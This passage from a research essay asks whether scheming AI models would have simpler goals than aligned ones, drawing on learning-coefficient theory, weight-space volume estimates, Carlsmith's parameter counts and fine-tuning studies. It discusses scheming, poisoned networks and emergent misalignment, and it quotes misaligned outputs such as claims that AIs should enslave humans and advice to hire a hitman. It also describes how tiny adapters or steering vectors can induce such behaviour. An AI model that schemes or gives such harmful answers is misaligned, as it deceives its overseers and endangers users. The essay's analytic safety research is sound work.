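At ε = 0.5, the logarithm is 1, so the formula gives λ/d equal to the number of bits per weight. A network that needs even one bit per weight would then have λ/d = 1, which is impossible because λ can't be more than d/2.

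The formula leaves out the constant c in the volume law, but c matters at a tolerance as large as 0.5 nats. In a space with billions of dimensions, c can be large or small enough to shift the figure by several bits per weight.

The change in the number of bits would be more informative than the number itself, because the constant cancels. Each time the tolerance halves, the bits per weight should go up by λ/d. If the loss constrains every weight quadratically, a tolerance four times smaller requires a grid twice as fine, so two halvings add one bit per weight and λ/d = 1/2, as expected. This method requires small tolerances, and even then the result might be far from λ/d, because rounding to an even grid may be a poor way to exploit the network's degeneracy.

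Urdshals and colleagues, citing Carlini and colleagues, note that a large fraction of a language model's capacity goes to memorising its training text. Much of the model's total learning coefficient may therefore have nothing to do with goals or planning.

### Measuring the volume itself

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate the volume directly, without first estimating its exponent. The volume is that of the region of weight space in which a network behaves almost like the trained one. They measure the difference in behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average extra loss, in nats, from predicting the original network's outputs with the altered network. They usually set the cutoff at 0.01 nats.

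Scherlis and Belrose pick a random direction from the trained weights and search for the distance r at which the divergence reaches the cutoff. In d dimensions, the volume of the region is proportional to the average of r^d over all directions. Some directions have no effect on the outputs, which would make the volume infinite, so they weight each point by the distribution from which the network's initial weights were drawn. The result is the probability that a random initialisation would land in the region.

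The estimate of this probability for Pythia 31M, a model with 31 million parameters, is about 1 in 10^360,000,000. That is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per parameter.

Computers usually store a weight in 16 or 32 bits, so 39 bits per weight is more than it takes to store the network exactly. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 39 bits are relative to the initial distribution, which may give very little probability to weights that have grown large in training. The true figure could also be much lower, because the method tends to underestimate the volume.

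This is because a few very long directions can account for nearly all of the volume, and a random sample will almost certainly miss them. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid that extends 1 unit from its center along half of its axes and 100 units along the other half. Its volume is that of a ball with a radius of 10, the geometric mean. In high dimensions, though, almost every random direction mixes short and long axes, and the short ones cause it to leave the region about 1.4 units from the center. With 31 million dimensions, the volume calculated from typical directions would be too small by about 26 million orders of magnitude.

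Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by choosing flatter directions more often and correcting for the choice. They estimate flatness from the running record that Adam, a common training algorithm, keeps of the size of each weight's gradients. This gave larger volume estimates, which are better here because the method is very unlikely to overestimate by much. The chance of overestimating by m orders of magnitude is at most 1 in 10^m. The published probability is therefore in effect a lower bound, and 39 bits per weight is an upper bound. It is unclear how far these bounds are from the true values.

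### Poisoned networks

Scherlis and Belrose also compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters each. They trained one normally and "poisoned" the other by rewarding it for doing badly on a separate set of images. The poisoned network still reached a low loss on the ordinary training data, but it did worse on new images.

At the end of training, the poisoned network had a smaller volume than the normal network, even when Scherlis and Belrose measured behaviour only on ordinary training images. For much of training, its volume had been larger. It fell below the normal network's at around 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network's performance on the poison set and on ordinary new images began to diverge. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the poisoning at first just held back learning, and that the network later had to encode additional behaviour.

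Here a network with hidden bad behaviour did have less volume around it, and Scherlis and Belrose hope that such measurements might one day help to detect scheming. But this is only weak evidence about schemers. The poisoned network had to learn an extra task, with its own training signal, while the simplicity argument is about a schemer that has learned the same things as an aligned model and has a simpler goal. The volume around one particular network may also be much smaller than the total volume that schemers of all kinds occupy.

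### From volume back to the coefficient

Scherlis and Belrose varied the cutoff to measure how fast the volume shrinks, which is what λ describes. For Pythia 31M, the slope was consistent with d/2, which would put the coefficient at its ceiling of about 15.5 million. Urdshals and colleagues, however, estimate coefficients in the hundreds for the Pythia models.

Scherlis and Belrose suggest that part of the gap may come from defining the region by behaviour, which is stricter than defining it by low loss. Another explanation they suggest is that weighting by the initial distribution limits how much the flat directions can contribute.

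The slope may also be partly an artifact of the method. The strip in the earlier example, where w₂ is free, has a λ of 1/2. If a fixed set of directions is chosen at random from its centre, almost none will point exactly along the strip, so the distance to the edge in each sampled direction will be proportional to √ε. At small ε, the area calculated from the squares of these distances is then proportional to ε, which would make λ equal to 1, the maximum for two weights. A very degenerate network could likewise give a slope of d/2 if none of the sampled directions is flat.

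Even if λ were at the ceiling, it would account for only a small part of the reported volume. At a tolerance of 0.01 nats, λ log(1/ε) would be about 71 million nats, while the probability of 1 in 10^(3.6×10⁸) corresponds to about 830 million. The rest would have to come from the constant c, which includes how steep the valley is and how spread out the initial weights are. The total may be a large overestimate, but it suggests that λ alone can't reliably describe volumes at tolerances like this one.

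These results leave a very wide range for the denominator. The true λ cannot exceed d/2, but it could be well below that, as in the linear networks. The sampled estimates of a few hundred are probably much too low, but there is no accepted way to correct them.

The numerator and denominator of the goal's share have to refer to the same tolerance, so dividing a count of goal weights by one of these estimates would be a mistake. A pointer of 10,000 weights can add up to 5,000 to λ, and dividing that by an estimate of 500 would give a goal share of 1,000%. A sampler with the same settings would probably undercount the goal weights too.

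In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, such a pointer could account for as much as 1% of the strict λ only if λ were 500,000 or less, about 1/6,900 of the ceiling. A λ that low would require far more degeneracy than the ten-matrix linear network has, but current measurements don't rule it out.

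## Estimates of how many parameters a goal needs

Carlsmith roughly estimates how many parameters a large model needs for a goal in two cases. Storing a concept such as honesty would take about a million parameters, while making a goal out of a concept the model already has would take about 50. Both figures are back-of-the-envelope calculations from 2023 rather than measurements, so they depend on the assumptions behind them.

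### Storing a concept

OpenAI's language model GPT-4 seems able to represent a very large number of complex human concepts, probably including honesty, helpfulness and reward. Carlsmith takes it to have around a trillion parameters, which also have to do everything else the model does. The cost of one such concept therefore can't be enormous, a point he first heard from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. To put a number on it, he assumes that:

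- the model has a trillion parameters
- at most 1% of its capacity goes to concepts as complex as honesty
- it knows at least 10,000 such concepts (Webster's unabridged dictionary has about 500,000 words).

One percent of a trillion parameters is 10 billion, or a million for each of the 10,000 concepts. Carlsmith compares this with the smallest possible goal for a schemer, which takes a single parameter. A schemer that left honesty out of its goal would then need at most 999,999 fewer parameters, or about a millionth of the model. He considers this estimate quite conservative.

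The trillion-parameter figure doesn't affect the share, because 1% divided by 10,000 is a millionth whatever the model's size. Carlsmith expects the share to be even smaller in future models. That is right if each concept takes the same number of parameters in those models, or if they represent more concepts. If the extra parameters store the same concepts in more detail, the share stays the same.

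The figure of a million parameters per concept is also an average. At most 100 of the 10,000 concepts could need 100 million parameters each, since together they would use up all 10 billion. A concept picked at random is therefore unlikely to need that many, but trainers don't pick their objective at random, and human values are a standard example of something complicated. Under these assumptions, the only firm limit on a single concept is the whole 10 billion, or 1% of the model.

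Dividing capacity by the number of concepts also assumes that each concept has its own weights. Honesty probably shares many of its weights with lying, promising and believing. Suppose that 9 billion of the 10 billion weights serve all 10,000 concepts and that the concepts divide the other billion equally. Honesty then uses just over 9 billion weights, but removing it would free only 100,000. The simplicity argument depends on how many weights a model saves by leaving something out, so in this case sharing makes the true figure smaller than Carlsmith's.

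### What a schemer has to know anyway

Carlsmith's main objection to the million-parameter figure is that a schemer wouldn't save those parameters, because it has to understand what its trainers mean by honesty to pass as honest. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Hubinger and others, similarly argues that the relevant complexity is roughly the length of a goal's description given a good world model, which aligned models and schemers both need. The parameters that store the concept of honesty therefore count as part of the world model, not as goal content.

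The remaining parameters are the extra ones needed to make the concept guide the model's behaviour. Carlsmith thinks this number could be extremely small, because training may be able to reuse the parameters that already represent the concept. He compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese aesthetic ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may be harder to learn, but once someone has learned both concepts, it isn't obvious that aiming at wabi-sabi takes more parameters than aiming at pleasure.

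Hubinger and his co-authors think the complexity a goal adds to a model depends heavily on the goal. They regard predicting the next token as an almost trivial goal to encode, since nearly all the difficulty is in modelling the world. They argue that satisfying human preferences is complex even with a perfect world model, and that even a pointer to those preferences might take many bits. Their argument that simplicity favours schemers over corrigibly aligned models requires this pointer to take many more bits than a very simple long-term goal.

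They also think that the number of parameters a goal needs can change with the kind of training. When a user prompts a predictive model to imitate a helpful person, the description of that person is in the prompt. If trainers instead use human feedback to make the model helpful in every conversation, the weights have to contain the description. That description could be longer than the description of a schemer with a simple goal, which works out for itself how to get high reward.

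Carlsmith says he is confused about why predicting the next token should be much simpler than seeking reward. A model trained with reinforcement learning presumably has a concept of reward too, and if it does, the only extra complexity is again in pointing to that concept.

### Pointers and the database picture

In the pointer picture, the part of the model that holds its goal contains something like "go for that", where "that" refers to a concept in the world model. Carlsmith asks why the pointer should take more parameters when the concept is more complex, since "go for that" is the same length whether "that" is pleasure or wabi-sabi.

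One possible answer uses an image that Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI safety researcher, suggested to him. In it, the model keeps its concepts in a numbered database, ordered from fewest to most parameters needed to store them. Pleasure takes 23 parameters and is number 15, while wabi-sabi takes 10,000 and is number 125,355. A pointer is a concept's number, so concepts further down the list have longer pointers.

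The difference in length is small, though. In binary, 15 has 4 digits and 125,355 has 17, so pointing to wabi-sabi takes 13 more bits, while storing it takes 9,977 more parameters. Hubinger expects schemers to win eventually as the training objective gets more complex. But in the database picture, the aligned model's pointer grows only logarithmically with the objective's position in the list, so an objective a thousand times further down needs a pointer about ten bits longer.

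Carlsmith doubts that even this difference is real. The database picture depends on a particular way of storing concepts and looking them up, and it doesn't explain why a concept that takes little space to store should also have a short address. If every address had the same length, as in ordinary computer memory, pleasure and wabi-sabi would both need 17 digits.

A neural network might not use addresses. Suppose it represents each concept as a direction in the space of its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. A pointer could then be a list of weights, one per dimension. In a model with 10,000 dimensions, pointing to pleasure would take 10,000 weights, and so would pointing to wabi-sabi. Each pointer would be much larger than a database address, but the difference in size between two goals' pointers could still be close to zero.

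### Fifty parameters for a pointer

Carlsmith's estimate for a pointer starts from a model with 2^50 concepts, about 10^15, any of which could become its goal. One can give each of them a different string of 50 bits, so a code for all of them needs no more than 50 bits on average. He then makes three assumptions:

- the model's code is reasonably efficient by this standard
- the simplest goal that earns maximum reward without scheming needs a pointer of roughly average length
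- each bit takes one parameter.

Pointing at the non-schemer's goal then takes at most 50 more parameters than pointing at the schemer's. In a trillion-parameter model, that is one twenty-billionth of the total. Carlsmith presents this as an intuition pump. He expects the details to be tricky and says he would be interested to see others work them out.

A trillion-parameter model can't store 2^50 concepts separately, because that would be more than a thousand concepts per parameter. It would have to build most of them from a smaller set. This doesn't change the estimate much, since the length of a pointer depends only on the logarithm of the number of concepts. A pointer takes 14 bits with 10,000 concepts and 19 bits with 500,000.

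The averaging step is weaker, because a code could give one of the 2^50 concepts a name a million bits long and raise the average by only about a billionth of a bit. So the argument limits how many bits a typical concept needs, and it applies to an aligned goal only if that goal is typical. Carlsmith states this assumption, but it is close to what he and Hubinger disagree about. If human preferences take many bits to locate in a world model, their pointer is longer than average.

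The rate of one parameter per bit is also assumed. One parameter could in principle hold several bits of a pointer, but training doesn't have to use weights that efficiently. Picking out one of 2^50 concepts takes 50 bits, so a list of 10,000 weights that does this uses 200 parameters per bit.

The model may also not store "human values" as a single concept. In his talk, Hubinger lists some targets a pointer might pick out by mistake: whatever a certain computer encodes, whatever a certain person says, or whatever the person in a certain chair says. Any of these might be hard to tell apart from the right target in training. If the model has no ready-made concept of the right target, the goal has to define it using other concepts. A goal that combined 1,000 concepts, with a 50-bit pointer to each, would take 50,000 parameters at Carlsmith's rate, plus however many it takes to specify how the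 concepts combine. The 50,000 parameters are a thousand times his figure but still one twenty-millionth of the model.

An aligned model might not need one exact target. Charlie Steiner, commenting under Hubinger's post, pointed out that there are multiple ways to extrapolate what a person wants, although he agreed that there are far more ways to be deceptive. If pointers to suitable targets are spread evenly through the database, doubling the number of them makes the shortest one about one bit shorter.

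The trainers' objective might also be much simpler than human values. Carlsmith notes that someone asking whether a misaligned model would be a schemer or misaligned in some other way can suppose that the objective was only to collect gold coins.

### Changing the inputs by factors of 100

Any of the inputs could be wrong by a large factor, so the table changes them by factors of 100, mostly in the direction that increases the number of parameters the goal needs.

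| Estimate | Change | Parameters | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing a concept | None | 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| | Concepts take up 100% of capacity, not 1% | 100 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| | The model knows 100 such concepts, not 10,000 | 100 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| | Both of these | 10 billion | 1 in 100 |
| | The model has 10 billion parameters, not a trillion | 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
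| Pointing at a concept | None | 50 | 1 in 20 billion |
| | 100 times as many concepts | 57 | 1 in 18 billion |
| | 100 parameters per bit | 5,000 | 1 in 200 million |
| | A pointer 100 times as long | 5,000 | 1 in 200 million |
| | The model has 10 billion parameters, not a trillion | 50 | 1 in 200 million |
| | The last three together | 500,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

The storage estimate reaches 1% only if a model uses all its capacity for 100 concepts, which is far too few for a model like GPT-4. The pointer estimate stays below 0.01% even when three of its inputs are each wrong by a factor of 100. So if a goal is even roughly like a pointer, it very likely takes up a tiny share of a large model's parameters.

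A goal's share of the learning coefficient λ can be larger than its share of the parameters. By the k/2 limit, Carlsmith's 50 weights can add at most 25 to λ. If the model's λ is at its ceiling, the shares in the table are also upper limits on the goal's share of λ. If λ is a tenth of its ceiling, as in the ten-matrix linear network, these limits are ten times higher.

For 50 weights to account for 1% of λ, the λ of a trillion-parameter model would have to be 2,500 or less. That is far below the ceiling of 500 billion and seems very unlikely. A 1% share is more plausible in the last row of the table, where the pointer could add as much as 250,000 to λ. This would be 1% if λ were 25 million, which is 1/200 of the ceiling for a model with 10 billion parameters, and that much degeneracy is possible.

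These conversions also assume that some weights serve only the goal, which may not be true if goal structure is spread across the network.

### The cheapest goal to point at

Schemers could have an advantage even if a goal accounts for only a small share of the learning coefficient. Carlsmith thinks the best version of the simplicity argument ignores how complex the concepts are and considers only how many extra parameters a model needs to turn each one into a goal. Training can produce a schemer with whichever suitable goal needs the fewest extra parameters, while far fewer goals are suitable for the other kinds of model.

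In his example, the trainers' objective is at position 12,634 in the database, reward is at position 35,364, and some goals that lead to scheming are among the first 100. In binary, these positions take 14, 16 and at most 7 digits. The schemer's goal therefore takes at least 7 fewer bits to specify than the trainers' objective and at least 9 fewer than reward.

The saving depends on how many goals lead to scheming. Suppose that one concept in a thousand would do so, and that these are scattered at random through a database of 2^50 concepts. The first of them will probably be around position 1,000, which takes about 10 bits to specify. If only one goal counts as aligned, its position will probably take close to 50 bits. The schemer therefore saves about 40 bits, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of goals that lead to scheming. If several goals count as aligned, the saving is the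 base-2 logarithm of the ratio of scheming goals to aligned goals.

Carlsmith warns against confusing the simplicity argument with the counting argument, which is based on how many goals lead to scheming. But in this toy model, the schemer's saving in bits is the counting argument on a logarithmic scale, so it adds no independent reason to expect schemers.

The goals probably aren't distributed at random, which could reduce the saving in parameters. If training selected whichever long-term goal took the fewest parameters to specify, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, if hydrogen took fewer parameters to specify. Carlsmith is sceptical of predictions like this. One could avoid them by supposing that concepts which matter during training take fewer parameters to turn into goals. But the trainers' objective and reward matter a great deal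 during training, so they should take fewer parameters too.

A schemer's goal also has to include more than a concept. It has to concern the long term, and Robert Kirk, commenting on Hubinger's post, questioned whether making a goal long-term is always a simple change. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a schemer also needs some way of telling how well its goal is being achieved in any possible state of the world. Hubinger and his co-authors call this a "camera", by analogy with a predictive model's account of how the world produces its data. They think the odds of getting a schemer rather than an aligned predictor probably depend mainly on which has the simpler camera. In the storage estimate, Carlsmith allows a schemer's goal only one parameter, which doesn't cover these extra requirements, so he is being generous to the simplicity argument.

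Hubinger would answer part of this by distinguishing weights from activations. In his talk, he says a schemer, unlike an aligned model, doesn't need weights that specify what its trainers want. It can work that out from its world model each time it runs, which adds nothing to the complexity of the weights.

This reply is strongest if the model derives the trainers' objective each time from general knowledge in its world model, rather than storing a concept of it that a goal could point to. But the schemer's weights still have to contain everything it uses to derive the objective. An aligned model could derive the objective the same way and adopt it as its goal, much as Kirk suggested for a stored reference, with only enough extra structure to pick out the result. This might be more than a schemer needs for gold coins, but there is no obvious reason for it to be large.

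A commenter asked Hubinger how much difference it would make to train with two or four times as much pressure against deception. He replied that this was only one or two bits. He would be surprised if deceptive and non-deceptive models were that close, in either direction, under almost any training setup.

Carlsmith concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals than the other kinds of model, but that the difference may be quite small. His estimate is compatible with Hubinger's expectation, because 50 bits is small compared with a trillion parameters but much more than one or two bits. The reason Carlsmith finds most convincing for training to favour simplicity is that a simpler algorithm leaves more parameters free to earn reward in other ways. Comparing the difference with the whole model suits that reason, since freeing 50 parameters out of a trillion would hardly help. The volume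 argument depends instead on the absolute difference between the two models, and 40 or 50 bits would be well above the ten that Hubinger regards as manageable.

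## What fine-tuning shows about the size of a change in goals

Carlsmith's figure of 50 parameters depends on a guess about how a model stores its goal. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, may make that guess unnecessary. If a small change to an aligned model's weights makes the model misaligned, that change contains everything that had to be different, wherever in the network the goal is stored.

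### The short-update argument

Let w be the weights of the aligned model and u the change, so that w + u is the misaligned model. Let K(w) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints w. One way to print the misaligned model is to print the aligned one and add u, so

K(w + u) ≤ K(w) + K(u) + c

where c is the length of the instructions for adding two lists of numbers. Subtracting u gives the same inequality in the other direction. The two shortest descriptions therefore differ by at most K(u) + c. If u consists of 10,000 numbers of 16 bits each, that is about 160,000 bits, however large the model is.

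Unlike Carlsmith's count, this argument works even if no weights serve only the goal. A goal might depend on concepts and habits of reasoning in every layer, but w already contains them, so the program for w + u doesn't have to specify them again.

However, the argument compares one particular pair of models, whereas Hubinger's compares the simplest models of each kind. If a short update could turn the simplest aligned model into a schemer, the simplest schemer could not be much more complex than the simplest aligned model. But Hubinger already thinks the simplest schemer is simpler. To show that it isn't much simpler, one would need a short update that turns the simplest schemer into an aligned model. Experiments start from whatever model is available, and nobody knows how close that model is to the simplest of its kind.

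### Why a short update can change the volume a lot

Even for a single pair, similar description lengths don't imply similar volumes. The shortest program describes one point in weight space, while the volume depends on how the loss behaves around that point. For example, a line of code can set the weights to the digits of pi, but the length of that code doesn't indicate how sensitive the loss is to changes in the weights.

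The code that Urdshals and colleagues use gives a b-bit name to a model that fills one part in 2^b of weight space. A program can use this code after a fixed-length preamble that explains it, so a model with a large volume always has a fairly short description, though a model with a tiny volume can also have a short description.

In the earlier example, a goal weight g switches on a module of M weights. Changing g from 0 to 1 takes one bit but raises the learning coefficient, λ, by M/2.

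The argument would also apply to volume if adding u to every weight setting in the low-loss region around the aligned model always gave another low-loss setting. The region around the misaligned model would then be at least as large. If subtracting u from every setting in the misaligned model's region also kept the loss low, the two volumes would be equal. In effect, the same changes to the weights must keep the loss low in both models. The loss doesn't have to rise by the same amount in both, because λ is the same as long as the rises match to within a constant factor. The condition fails in the switch example because changing the module's weights is harmless when g is 0 but raises the loss when g is 1.

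### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case of a small dataset changing a model's apparent values is emergent misalignment, in which a model misbehaves broadly after training on narrow harmful data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Each answer contained a security flaw that it did not mention.

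The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks, as expected. But it also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. For example, it said that AIs should enslave humans, and it suggested that someone fed up with her husband hire a hitman. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Among other fine-tuned models, the rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

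Models didn't show this effect when they were trained on secure code, when they were trained to comply with harmful requests, or when they were trained on the same insecure code but the user in the training data had asked for it, for example for a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model responds to the intent behind the assistant's answers, not just to their content.

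The effect also appeared in a base model, which has had no training as an assistant. So undoing the safety training that companies add at the end can't fully explain it.

The exact rates are not very reliable. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the measured rate changed substantially depending on which AI judge or threshold was used to score the same answers. The same work found that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of capability, which matters because Δλ compares equally capable models.

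### The smallest update that produces it

Betley and colleagues' results do not show how small the change in the weights can be. A common way to limit the change is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices. Training adjusts only these two matrices. For a matrix with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, a LoRA of rank r has r(d_in + d_out) adjustable numbers. At rank 1, the added matrix is one column multiplied by one row.

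Betley and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment by training one such adapter on risky financial advice. They used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with about 14 billion weights, and also saw a large jump in misaligned answers.

The size of an adapter depends on which matrix it modifies, but we can estimate it roughly from a smaller model in the same family. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) reports that rank-1 adapters for all the adapted matrices of Qwen2.5-7B have about 2.5 million numbers in total. A related method that trains one number per matrix uses 196 numbers for this model, so there are 196 adapted matrices, and the average adapter has about 13,000 numbers. Matrices in the 14-billion-weight model are probably somewhat larger. If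 we allow 20,000 numbers for one adapter, it is about 1/700,000 the size of the model, and at 16 bits per number it takes 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes.

The adapter's 320,000 bits are a small fraction of the model, but well above the ten thousand bits that Hubinger said might mean rebuilding the training process. The true difference in description length could be far smaller, because the adapter may contain a lot that has nothing to do with misalignment, such as the style of financial advice.

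Rao and colleagues, following earlier work, multiplied the adapter's product by 256, so even a short update, one with few numbers, may move the model a long way in weight space. The short-update argument doesn't depend on this distance, but the two models are less likely to have similar neighbourhoods if they are far apart.

A similar effect is possible without changing the weights. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports broad misalignment from adding a fixed vector to a model's activations while it runs. The vector comes from the difference between the activations of a fine-tuned model and those of the original. It has one number per activation dimension, usually a few thousand in models of this size, and most of its harmful effect came from a few directions. Stronger steering wasn't always more harmful, because the model's text became incoherent beyond a moderate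 strength.

The effect of the rank-1 adapter may be less stable than it first appears. Rao and colleagues alternated between training on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 examples of safe advice seemed enough to restore the model's good behaviour, and a second round of risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers in their data were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. They also found that abrupt changes in the adapter's direction, which Turner and colleagues had linked to the onset of misalignment, didn't consistently coincide with misaligned answers.

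### Broad and narrow solutions

A model could fit the financial data by giving bad financial advice and behaving well otherwise. It isn't clear why training so often finds the broad solution instead, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* calls the explanation contested. If the broad solution has more volume, that would be a case of volume affecting a model's apparent values.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrow solution by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the risky financial advice with several schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate. They searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. A large gap between their alignment scores would have suggested a separate minimum with less broad misalignment. The largest gap they found was small, and it shrank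 as they evaluated more answers. In most of their experiments with other models and datasets, misalignment increased as the training loss fell.

This is weak evidence that the narrow solution is hard to find, and weaker evidence that it has a small volume. All the runs used the same data and starting model. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the runs may have ended up at the same minimum, or at different minima that all produce broad misalignment.

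Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared the two solutions more directly. Zhang and colleagues cite their work as showing that the general solution is much easier to achieve than the narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, describe the same work as showing that the general solution has lower loss. Lower loss, a smaller update and greater stability would each make a solution easier to learn, but only stability comes close to measuring volume.

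A lower loss favours the broad solution through the nL term in the free energy formula, whatever the volumes are. The size of the update measures how far a solution is from the starting point. If the prior is a Gaussian centred on the original weights, with standard deviation σ in every direction, its log density at a distance |u| is lower than at the centre by |u|²/(2σ²) nats. An update half as long lowers the log density by a quarter as much. The prior therefore makes nearby solutions more probable, but by an amount that does not depend on the loss tolerance ε, so it has no effect on λ.

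Stability under random disturbances does depend on the width of the low-loss region, and small differences in width can multiply into a huge difference in volume. If one solution's region is 1% wider than another's in each of 20,000 directions, its volume is 1.01^20,000, or about 10^86, times as large. But if the widths differ by the same 1% at every loss tolerance ε, this too changes only the constant c, not λ. The solutions differ in λ only if the ratio of their widths keeps changing as ε shrinks. Random disturbances also tend to miss the flattest directions, which was the main difficulty in Scherlis and Belrose's volume estimates.

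Comparisons of this kind are between a model that is harmful everywhere and one that is harmful in one domain. The simplicity argument needs a comparison between an aligned model and a schemer, which might give a different result. Fine-tuning also doesn't always produce the broad solution. Drake and Eberstadt found broad misalignment after low-rank training on insecure code but almost none after full fine-tuning on the same data.

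### How much training has to change

Small updates proved effective well before anyone used them to study misalignment. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) trained RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 335 million weights, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. They adjusted a short list of numbers rather than each weight separately, and used a fixed random rule to turn the list into a change to all the weights. About 200 numbers were enough to reach 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning.

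A task's intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of trainable parameters that reaches 90% of full fine-tuning's performance. "Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning" interprets it as the length of the shortest description of the task for someone who already has the pretrained model. Intrinsic dimension generally decreased with model size and fell during pretraining. The 90% standard is fairly lenient. If full fine-tuning gets 85% of two-choice questions right, the target is 76.5%, and random guessing would get 50%.

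A rough argument gives an upper bound on the learning coefficient, λ, from these 200 numbers. In three-dimensional space, a random plane can easily cross a nearby curve, while a random line will almost certainly miss it. Similarly, if searching combinations of 200 random directions finds a solution, the solutions probably satisfy no more than about 200 independent constraints. If the loss rises quadratically as each constraint is violated, each adds 1/2 to λ, so λ is at most about 100.

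But that would be the coefficient of the sentence task alone. The loss for this task doesn't penalise the model for forgetting its other knowledge, so the coefficient leaves out the constraints from pretraining, which probably account for nearly all of the full model's λ. Urdshals and colleagues caution that it is unclear how intrinsic dimension relates to the effective dimension of the whole pretrained model.

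More recent experiments use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. This is closer to the way many people expect a model to acquire goals. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematical word problems by adjusting only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. A fixed rule turned these numbers into changes throughout the network. Accuracy on new problems rose from 76% to 91%. With 120 numbers, it reached 95%.

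Training the model to imitate written solutions worked much less well with so few numbers, reaching 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model which imitates text has to absorb many details that don't matter for the task, whereas a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt. Their training run went through the problems three times, with four attempts at each problem, so the rewards contained at most 90,000 bits.

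The rewards give another version of the short-update argument. Someone who had the starting model, the problems, the training program and its random choices could reproduce the trained model exactly from a record of the rewards. Given those things, describing the trained model therefore takes at most 90,000 more bits, even if training changed every weight. The same bound doesn't apply to describing the original model given the trained one, because training can't generally be run backwards.

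When reinforcement learning is free to change all the weights, it changes many of them, though most stay nearly the same. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same to within 0.00001, compared with only 6% to 15% after ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

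Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training with all weights frozen except those that had changed in the first run, and got almost the same model. The changed weights were a minority, but they were spread over nearly all the matrices, and the changes had almost the highest rank possible, unlike the low-rank updates of a LoRA. They think the updates are sparse mainly because the model trains on text similar to what it already produces. Supervised fine-tuning on such text also left most weights unchanged.

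Some of the sparsity may come from rounding. The models store weights in a 16-bit format in which a weight of 0.01 can change only in steps of about 0.00006, so saving a model in this format erases smaller changes.

Fine-tuning that changes only a minority of a large model's weights can still change billions of them. Reinforcement learning on mathematics changed 31.5% of the weights in one seven-billion-weight model, or about 2.2 billion. Just listing which weights changed would take about six billion bits without further compression.

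The table compares the updates, counting 16 bits for each number.

| Update | Numbers | Bits | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics by reinforcement learning, 7B model (Morris and colleagues) | 13 | 208 | 1 in 590 million |
| Sentence comparison, RoBERTa-Large (Aghajanyan and colleagues) | about 200 | about 3,300 | 1 in 1.6 million |
| Risky advice, one rank-1 adapter, 14B model (Rao and colleagues) | 20,000 at a rough estimate | 320,000 | 1 in 700,000 |
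| Rank-1 adapters on all adapted matrices, 7B model (*How Low Can You Go*) | 2.5 million | 40 million | 1 in 3,000 |
| Mathematics by unrestricted reinforcement learning, 7B model (Mukherjee and colleagues) | 2.2 billion | 35 billion, plus the list of positions | 1 in 3 |

The top and bottom rows both describe reinforcement learning on mathematics in models of about the same size. The models and training data differ, so the results are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that the number of weights that change is a poor guide to how much information the change requires. For the same reason, the sparsity that Mukherjee and colleagues found doesn't put a tight limit on a goal's share of λ. If all the changed weights held the goal, the k/2 limit would allow those 2.2 billion weights to add as much as 1.1 billion to λ.

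The 13-number result may partly reflect what the model already knew. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining, and the Llama models they tested needed more numbers to do as well. An update can be very short if it only makes a model use an ability it already has. Updates that make a model misaligned may be short for the same reason.

### A goal or a manner of responding

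These results can measure the size of a goal only if the fine-tuned models acquired one. Betley and colleagues don't think they did, at least in the usual sense. They describe emergent misalignment as "diffuse, non-goal-directed harmful behaviours" and distinguish it from cases in which a model pursues the wrong objective.

The pattern of answers suggests that fine-tuning did not make these models want a particular outcome. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers to most of the test questions. It gave more misaligned answers when it had to write them as Python code, which resembled its training data. A model trained on number sequences with sinister associations likewise misbehaved most when the questions looked like its training examples. An agent that wanted a particular outcome might sometimes hide this, but it would have no obvious reason to be more open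 about it in Python.

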